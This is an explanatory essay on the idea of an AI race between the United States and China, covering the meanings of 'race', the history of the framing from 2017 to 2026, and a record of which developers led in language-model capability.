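# The AI race between nations and the number of frontier developers

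## What does it mean to call AI development a race?

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are in the United States or China, and American politicians, executives and journalists commonly describe their work as a race between the two countries. The White House made this description official policy in July 2025, when it declared in *America's AI Action Plan* that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". But people use the word "race" to mean several different things, and what it would take to win depends on which one they mean.

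### How developers build and compare language models

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its parameters (or "weights"), often hundreds of billions of numbers, together determine which fragment is likely to come next. To train the model, the developer starts with random values for these numbers, runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the prediction slightly better. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems that a computer can mark automatically, such as those in mathematics and programming. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an "agent" that carries out tasks using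 other software.

All this takes compute (processing power), data, skilled researchers and a lot of money. Developers need so much compute because deep learning, the prevailing method, performs steadily better with ever larger amounts of data and computing power (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law-firm blog's summary of an international scientific review. A leading AI chip of the period performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need about 3,000 years to do that many. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about twelve days at full speed, but chips rarely run at full speed, so in practice it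 would take weeks. The developer pays for the chips, electricity and salaries before the model has earned anything. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) already described industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talent.

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be chemistry exam questions, or faults in real software for the model to repair. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores, and a capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. Nearly every statement that some company or country is "ahead" rests on these measurements, which are less reliable than the rankings suggest. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) claimed that nobody can say with confidence which of two models is smarter. That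 is about right for close rivals, whose order can change with the choice of test, but it seems too strong for models a generation apart, where most benchmarks agree. A frontier model is one at or near the top when it comes out, and an organisation that trains such models is a frontier developer.

Developers also differ in what they release. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers and sells access to the model's answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model without asking permission, and the developer can't take it back. Even if a model is closed, a rival can collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

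### Four meanings of "race"

In the most dramatic sense, an AI race is a contest with a finish line, won by the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a fairly strict definition, under which an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. A company that works quickly because customers are waiting is not racing in this sense.

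On this view, the winner would get a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a technological lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the race has a finish line only if winning brings such an advantage. Countries compete over national income, but "there is no GDP race", because no level of income makes one country the winner and the other the loser. If AGI merely made its owner richer and stronger, the loser could eventually catch up, and coming second would be much less frightening. The competitors might be companies, government-backed companies, or governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports all three patterns from exercises in which people played out the development of advanced AI.

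The space race is the usual precedent, and it had an end point that everyone could see. The Soviet Union put the first person into space, the United States landed the first people on the Moon, and then, as Axios recalls, both countries gave up on going further for decades. AGI has no equivalent marker, and Rendall and colleagues mention scholars who maintain that it has already arrived. If those scholars are right, somebody reached AGI without coming to dominate anyone. This suggests that the prize people have in mind is a decisive advantage, and that AGI is only a guess about the point at which someone would gain it.

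The usual candidate for producing such an advantage is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one, so that a lead of a few months compounds until nobody can close it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) take this possibility seriously but doubt that the returns would grow fast enough, since chips, factories and electricity would still limit progress. They think a lasting military victory would require the leader to use its lead to disable the rival permanently, by conquest, by destroying its capacity for AI research, or by threatening annihilation. Most listeners would not understand "winning a race" to mean disabling a rival in these ways.

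In an arms race, by contrast, each side builds because the other does. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the idea to the late nineteenth century, when Britain built warships to stay ahead of its European competitors and they built warships to catch up. Scholars of international relations call the underlying mechanism the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. The competitors are governments and their armed forces. Winning means little more than not falling behind, and the contest can continue for as long as both sides can afford it. The nuclear build-up of the Cold War lasted decades and produced a stalemate.

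(Nuclear weapons supply an example of the finish-line kind as well. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, points out that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first during the Second World War, while it is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made such a difference in the Cold War. So a comparison of AI with "the bomb" settles very little until the speaker says which decade is meant.)

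Lewis thinks AI development is not an arms race, since AI is a software tool and the companies making it aren't stockpiling weapons. Earlier arms races could also be measured simply, by counting battleships or missiles, but AI has no such measure. Most scholars seem to agree that the arms-race label doesn't fit AI as a whole. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to reject it because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and many prefer "technology race". They accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military applications. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, asserted that military AI "is going to be a race".

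A third contest is over whose products and standards the world uses. The White House plan pursues this aim alongside the others, calling for the spread of American AI systems, computing hardware and standards abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, gave an unusually concrete test, which Kahl and Mitre quote in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" is everything from chips and data centres up to the models and technical standards. Sacks would count 80 percent on Chinese technology as losing. His test doesn't cover an even split, which is possible, and a country that passed it one year could fail it a few years later. The competitors in this contest are exporters, and their governments help with finance and diplomacy.

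Having the best model doesn't guarantee winning the race. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in Roggeveen's Lowy Institute article, judged in late 2025 that Chinese models were behind American ones but had found customers overseas, including American technology companies, because anyone could download them. Writers who care most about how AI is used tend not to describe the race as a sprint. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes a "diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the spread of a technology through an economy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise expects that the country that builds the most advanced models first will not necessarily gain the largest advantage.

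Finally, "race" can mean ordinary commercial rivalry. The competitors are companies, many of them in the same country, and Lewis recommends measuring this rivalry by revenue and market share. Nobody wins permanently, and several firms can do well at once. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson described the leading developers as changing places on the leaderboards every month. This competition can be fierce and can push firms to cut corners on safety, even if no government takes part and nobody believes there is a finish line.

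These contests can run at the same time and have different leaders. Kahl and Mitre distinguish five races. They thought the United States narrowly led the sprint for AGI but was in a far more precarious position in adopting AI in the armed forces and the wider economy, and in supplying it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they want both countries to stay out of. A claim that America leads, or that China is catching up, therefore means little unless the reader knows which contest it refers to.

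### Under way, unavoidable, or worth winning

Whichever meaning a speaker has in mind, they can make three separate claims about a race: the descriptive claim that one is under way, the predictive claim that one will happen whatever anyone does, and the prescriptive claim that our country should try to win. A person can consistently hold any one of these without the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not believe in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun. They mention a detailed scenario in which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted a race between the United States and China without endorsing one. Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, considers competition between nations inevitable but argues, in the anthology announced in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), that treating it as an arms race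 can be counterproductive.

Evidence for the descriptive claim that countries are racing has to concern what they are trying to do, because two countries can both make rapid progress without either trying to beat the other to a goal. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, though they accepted that a narrative of a race had taken hold in the United States.

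The predictive claim usually rests on a piece of game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the version that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

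Only the order of the numbers matters. A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

The dispute is over the numbers, since the conclusion follows from them. Suppose that racing while the other country holds back is dangerous, for instance because a country in a hurry might lose control of what it builds, and is therefore worth 2.5 to the racer instead of 4. Each country then does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. A race can still happen, but it is no longer unavoidable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines a related possibility, that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

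Expectations also connect the claims to one another. Arbel and Tokson warn that if American officials announce a race and spend accordingly, Chinese officials may take that as a sign of hostile intent and respond in kind, creating the race the Americans announced. This is also a reason to distinguish talk of a race from the race itself, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh did in 2018 when they assessed the risks of each.

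Politicians often make the three claims in a single sentence. When Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was asked about AI regulation on CNN on 13 September 2026, he replied, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). By "overlap" he presumably meant "overtake". The four biggest American AI developers had endorsed slowing down shortly before the interview, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

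In this sentence, Johnson assumes that China and the United States are racing toward the same goal (descriptive), predicts that China would keep going if America stopped (predictive), and concludes that Congress must not impose a stop (prescriptive). The word "cannot" makes his recommendation sound like a fact. He offered no separate support for the first two claims, and he didn't say whether China would be overtaking America in progress toward AGI, in weapons or in sales.

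Two days later, Johnson told reporters that the companies should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). But a slowdown of a given length would let China gain the same ground whether the companies chose it or Congress ordered it. Johnson could reasonably reply that companies can start again the moment they see a rival gaining, whereas a law is slow to repeal. That reply concerns how flexible a pause should be and leaves open whether to have one. Johnson also expected Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" on AI when they met later that month. If such commitments could hold, China would not necessarily keep going while America stopped.

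People who want to win can also disagree about what the rules should be. In November 2026 John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said that he too wanted American frontier AI to be the best in the world (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). But he doubted that AI needed an unlimited ability to improve itself, and he wanted safeguards on it, pointing out that the United States already regulates nuclear weapons and requires aircraft to meet certain rules before they enter service.

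## How did the US–China race become the usual description?

Decades before anyone spoke of an AI race with China, Americans worried about losing one to Japan. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts and rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded companies selling related software, and the writer Pamela McCorduck wrote a popular book that presented the project as a challenge to the world. American computer firms set up a joint research company, Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a machine-intelligence programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years. The Americans who raised the alarm were right about Japan's ambitions, but the project wound down in the early 1990s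 without commercial success, largely because ordinary computers improved faster than its specialised ones.

### Technological leadership, 2017 to 2021

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set goals for 2030. English-language accounts differ on how ambitious the main goal was. Transformer describes it as becoming "a world leader" in AI, whereas *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says China aims to be "the global leader". Chinese has no word for "a" or "the", and *zhuyao*, the plan's adjective for the innovation centre China should become, can mean either "major" or "main". The goal requires China to surpass every other country only if *zhuyao* means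 "main".

The best-known slogan came from Russia, where Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the leader in the world". He also said that he wouldn't want anyone to gain a monopoly, but people rarely repeat that part. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the Washington think tank CSIS paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that described the technological contest as at least as consequential as the space race.

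Technology executives soon used the idea to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American firms would fall behind competitors working under different rules. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks companies had been using China as an argument against regulation since the mid-2010s. The argument may therefore slightly predate the 2017 Chinese plan that supposedly prompted it, although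 "mid-2010s" could include that year.

Meanwhile Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The commissioners sent Congress an interim report in November 2019 and a final one in March 2021, in which they wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They wanted more federal money for research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on the sale of chipmaking equipment. They saw a contest for technological leadership across the economy, science and the armed forces. They said it was not like the race to the Moon, and their case didn't depend on AGI being close.

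The race framing had critics from the start. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could help start one and could displace discussion of other ways to develop the technology. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated their point and added that a race makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely, even if it is "a mere narrative", because people divide the world into their own team and the opposing team.

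The idea had reached presidential politics by 2019, when Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination, said in a televised debate that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, replied that machine learning is a large set of statistical methods with uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, so it is far from clear what winning would mean. They compared American fears of China with earlier fears of the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s and of Japan in the 1980s, and attributed all three to insecurity about America's own power.

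The comparison with Japan now looks weak, because Chinese developers went on to produce highly capable models and the Fifth Generation project produced nothing comparable. But Pascal and Hwang did take China seriously. They called American leadership in AI "imperative" and supported spending to stay ahead in military uses. They also pointed out that Schmidt's commission had itself suggested official talks with China and Russia about AI in nuclear command, and they thought this suggestion had received too little attention.

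### AGI first, 2022 to 2024

The idea that AGI was the prize circulated in private long before it appeared in official documents. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

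Officials adopted the idea some years later. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that people working on AI policy in 2021 and 2022 were concerned about anyone misusing advanced AI. Their concern came to focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and might also reach AGI first, which would give it advantages that nobody specified. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and senior officials became more worried about AGI.

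Transformer identifies three beliefs that became popular in Washington policy circles at this time: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The case for racing to AGI needs something like all three. If AGI is decades away, today's lead will probably be gone before it matters. If it arrives gradually, the rival has time to copy each step. And if being first doesn't bring lasting dominance, reaching AGI first won't end the race.

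In 2024 several people made this case in public. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this line as an example of the argument for racing. In October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping the necessary chips from its rivals. He called this an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from RAND.

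In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had reportedly told officials that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI.

The Biden administration never set up such a programme, but its senior officials seem to have shared much of the outlook. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's "high command" came back to China.

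### DeepSeek R1 as a "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. The next day, Alexandr Wang, who headed the training-data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang is very unlikely to have been responding to R1, because few Americans had heard of it yet.

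The alarm over R1 came about a week later. Investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips, and on 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were using this phrase and described the release as a wake-up call. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that writers at Xinhua, China's state news agency, welcomed R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead.

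Both reactions overstated what had happened. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, while R1 came four months after OpenAI had released a preview of a model that worked in the same way. The surprise was how little compute DeepSeek appeared to have needed to catch up. This made it a serious rival but did not put it in the lead.

Liu and Widder compared how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after the release: the US government, Chinese state media, users of Reddit, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American export controls. American officials treated the chips as evidence of a leak in those controls, while Xinhua's writers said they showed that a blockade had failed. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu,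 engineers who cheered DeepSeek also noted that it depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. The official texts therefore emphasized the national contest much more than the online discussions did, though users of two websites are a poor sample of either country.

American officials also interpreted R1 in a way that would have been hard to refute. They concluded from DeepSeek's success that the export controls needed tightening, but if it had done badly, they could have concluded that the controls were working. David Sacks, the White House adviser, used R1 to argue for looser rules on developing AI. He said that R1 showed the race to be "very competitive", and that Trump had therefore been right to revoke Biden's order, which in his view had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

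### American technology everywhere, 2025

Several of Trump's officials did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That judgment looks premature after the advances of 2026. If AGI is not about to arrive, the case for selling chips to China is stronger. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which had the most to gain, said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

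In this third version, the prize was worldwide use of American technology, so selling chips to China could now seem patriotic. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest should see such a sale as helping the enemy, but someone who measures the race by market share, as Sacks did, would count it as an American gain.

In May 2025 senators held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and Trump signed deals to supply AI chips to Middle Eastern allies. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, saw these events as signs that the contest now included standards and adoption as well as models. That July, the AI Action Plan made exporting American technology official policy. Phenomenal World (2025), a journal of political economy, argued that the change came about because American technology executives had reached the limits of what they could earn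 under the hardware controls and were looking for growth abroad.

The older prizes stayed in use, particularly among the AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that when the White House asked for suggestions for its plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Anthropic continued to argue for keeping chips from China, while Nvidia, which also wanted America to win, wanted the opposite policy. In a policy paper described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United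 States locks in its lead in compute and one in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI.

### The rhetoric of autumn 2026

Zuckerberg repeated a version of his 2018 argument in August 2026, when he wrote about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a cruder version of Putin's sentence from nine years earlier. Rendall and colleagues quote both men as examples of the American race narrative.

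Later that month Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The White House also announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. This was an odd choice for a cooperative project, since people who believe in a race with a finish line commonly use the term for what lies beyond it.

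By 2026, Chinese state media sounded less triumphant than Xinhua had in early 2025. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), published in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, asked whether the leading technological powers could compete and cooperate without letting their rivalry "harden into domination or permanent confrontation". Chinese officials may sincerely hold this view, but they would have reason to promote it anyway, because Americans use the idea of a race to justify withholding chips from China.

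ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that American analysts expected the competition to continue after the summit, though they accepted that AI posed a risk to both countries. In November, Liu and Widder observed that each major Chinese release, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, still led people in Washington and Silicon Valley to ask who was winning.

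### Who spread the idea, and why

Technology companies and investors did much to spread the framing, according to *When the chips are down*, a paper that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released in April 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 warning. The four writers trace the framing's history. Judging by the Transformer article, which draws largely on the paper, they follow executives' and investors' public statements from 2017 onwards in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional testimony. They then compare those statements with the policies the speakers wanted, such as export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, and with what the speakers stood to gain.

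Many of them stood to gain a great deal. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Palantir won government contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In an essay that opposed safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and his investment firm paid for a campaign against a Californian safety bill. Krishnan had been a partner at that firm before he joined the White House. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, previously worked at Scale AI.

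Evidence of this kind shows who promoted the idea and who profited, but not what officials would have believed without that promotion. Profiting from the idea also doesn't prove that someone promoted it insincerely. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund. Transformer reports that it manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He would benefit if governments took his advice, but someone who believed his forecast would have made the same investments.

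Yi-Ling Liu, one of the paper's four authors, wrote the Transformer article, and Hashim is Transformer's editor, so the article is not independent confirmation of the paper. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which also funds the Tarbell Center, where she is a resident journalist. Her article also says that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and that it funded RAND and CSET, a Georgetown research centre, both of which she thinks helped to shape the Biden administration's view of China. She would probably have left this out if she had wanted to flatter the foundation, but readers can't tell how much further she might have pressed the point if Transformer had other funders.

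The other explanation is that officials reached the same view because they had real security concerns. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature and attributed the framing largely to governments that see AI as a matter of national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticizes the consequences of the framing, but also treats national security as central to it, alongside commercial interests. So does Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, who thinks American strategy rests on an incomplete understanding but accepts that the concerns behind it are genuine. China had published a plan to lead in AI, and American officials would have been negligent to ignore AI's military uses.

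The export controls of October 2022 are the best evidence for this explanation. They closed a large market to American hardware companies, and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, reports that later restrictions left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Officials like Matheny don't fit the view that companies persuaded Washington it was in a race, though some AI developers certainly welcomed the policy. Commercial motives explain much more about why firms used China as an argument against regulation, since avoiding regulation plainly benefited them.

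Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone further elsewhere, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That may be right about the story's origins, but it leaves open how many of those actors believed it. The events of 2025 suggest that the framing didn't simply follow from an assessment of the threat. Within a few months the White House stopped treating AGI as the goal of the race and began to reverse its policy on chips, yet it kept describing a race with China. Officials who saw AI as one part of a wider rivalry would have had no reason to drop the word "race", and neither would companies that found it useful.

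## Which developers have led in language models, and when?

Google led in 2018, and OpenAI has led most of the time since 2020. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026, narrowly lost it to OpenAI in September and had regained it by November, with OpenAI and Google close behind. Other companies have come near the top without reaching it. Since 2023, every leading model has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress.

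### Google and OpenAI before 2023

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design they had built for translation. Earlier designs mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares every word with every other word to determine which ones matter for interpreting each. Because these comparisons don't depend on one another, a chip can do thousands at once, which made it practical to train much larger models on much more text. OpenAI used the published design for its first GPT model a year later.

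Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Google trained it to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides, which made it good at classifying text and finding answers in a passage but poor at writing. It set records on eleven tasks. Within months, Microsoft beat it on GLUE, a set of nine comprehension tests, with a system built on BERT.

OpenAI trained its models to predict the next word. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI held back the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. OpenAI was therefore briefly ahead in writing in 2019, while Google, Microsoft and Facebook took turns leading in comprehension. GPT-3, released in May 2020, could do both kinds of task. It could translate, do simple arithmetic or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-3 led in the range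 of tasks it could do, but on many comprehension tests it still scored below smaller models that developers had trained for that one test.

No model was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-3 until other developers trained models of similar size in 2021 and 2022. In April 2022 Google presented PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but didn't let the public use it. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, and that November it released ChatGPT, which was built on an improved version. Google probably still had the more capable model at the end of 2022, though ChatGPT was certainly better known.

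Any claim about which developer led in these years is at best probable, because most of the evidence comes from developers' own papers, and each developer chose its own tests. Epoch AI has extended its capability index back to December 2021 but urges caution about any score from before 2023. The extended index still doesn't cover GPT-3's first year and a half.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

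A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. At first every model fails it, and later every model passes, and at either end it can't separate a good model from a better one. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (itself one of the developers on the list) described a way around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assume that

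expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, a model with capability 140 should score 50 percent, one at 130 should score 12 percent, and one at 150 should score 88 percent. Between 160 and 170 the expected score rises by less than two percentage points, so the benchmark is no longer informative in that range.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models share benchmarks with each. A high score on a hard benchmark raises a model's estimated capability more than a high score on an easy one, and the difficulties are estimated from the data rather than set by hand.

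Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. It refits the statistical model whenever it adds benchmarks or AI models, so old scores can change.

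The best available score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before then. At the recent rate, gains in points can be converted into months of progress. For example, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its best score rose from 134.3 to 141.8, a gain of 7.5 points, or about six months of progress.

The conversion from points to months is only an average. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 7.3 points more. That difference converts to just under six months, but GPT-5 came out almost eight months after o1. The rate also varies by period. Epoch AI later estimated 14 points a year for reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and 6 for the earlier kind, so a gap equal to six months of progress at the faster rate is more than a year of progress at the slower one.

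### The record, 2018 to December 2026

The scores below for 2023 onward come from the 1 September 2026 version of the index. Newer versions cover the autumn, as does a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models for buyers.

| Lead began | Developer | Model | Evidence | Lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2018 | Google | BERT | Records on 11 tasks, in Google's own tests | A few months |
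| Feb 2019 | OpenAI (writing only) | GPT-2 | Records on 7 of 8 text-prediction datasets, in OpenAI's tests | About 6 months |
| Aug 2019 | No clear leader | Models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft | Records on different tests | About 9 months |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | Ten times the size of earlier models of its type; many tasks from a few examples | Over a year; the end is unclear |
| Apr 2022 | Google | PaLM | Beat earlier results from a few examples on 28 of 29 English tasks, in Google's tests | Up to 11 months |
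| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Index 126.2 | 352 days |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Index 126.5 | 40 days |
| 9 Apr 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | Index 127.6, then 128.8 | 72 days |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Index 130 | 84 days |
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | Index 136.6, then 142.7 | 194 days |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Index 144.6 | 22 days |
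| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | Index 147.1, rising to 150.3 | 216 days |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Index 153.1 | 23 days |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | Index 155.1, rising to 161.7 | 180 days |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Index 162.5 | 84 days |
| Early Sep 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Index 166 and 164; tied at 53 on the rival index | At most until November |
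| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Index 174; first on the rival index with 65 | Still ahead in early December |

GPT-4's lead is the longest that Epoch AI has recorded. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. It is hard to say exactly when GPT-4's lead ended. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, claimed record results on 30 of 32 benchmarks and opened it to the public in February 2024, but Epoch AI's index has no score for it. Claude 3 Opus then beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, which I would call a draw, since the 90 percent interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 121 to 130. On these figures, the first models clearly better than GPT-4 were OpenAI's own o1 models, which came out eighteen months after it.

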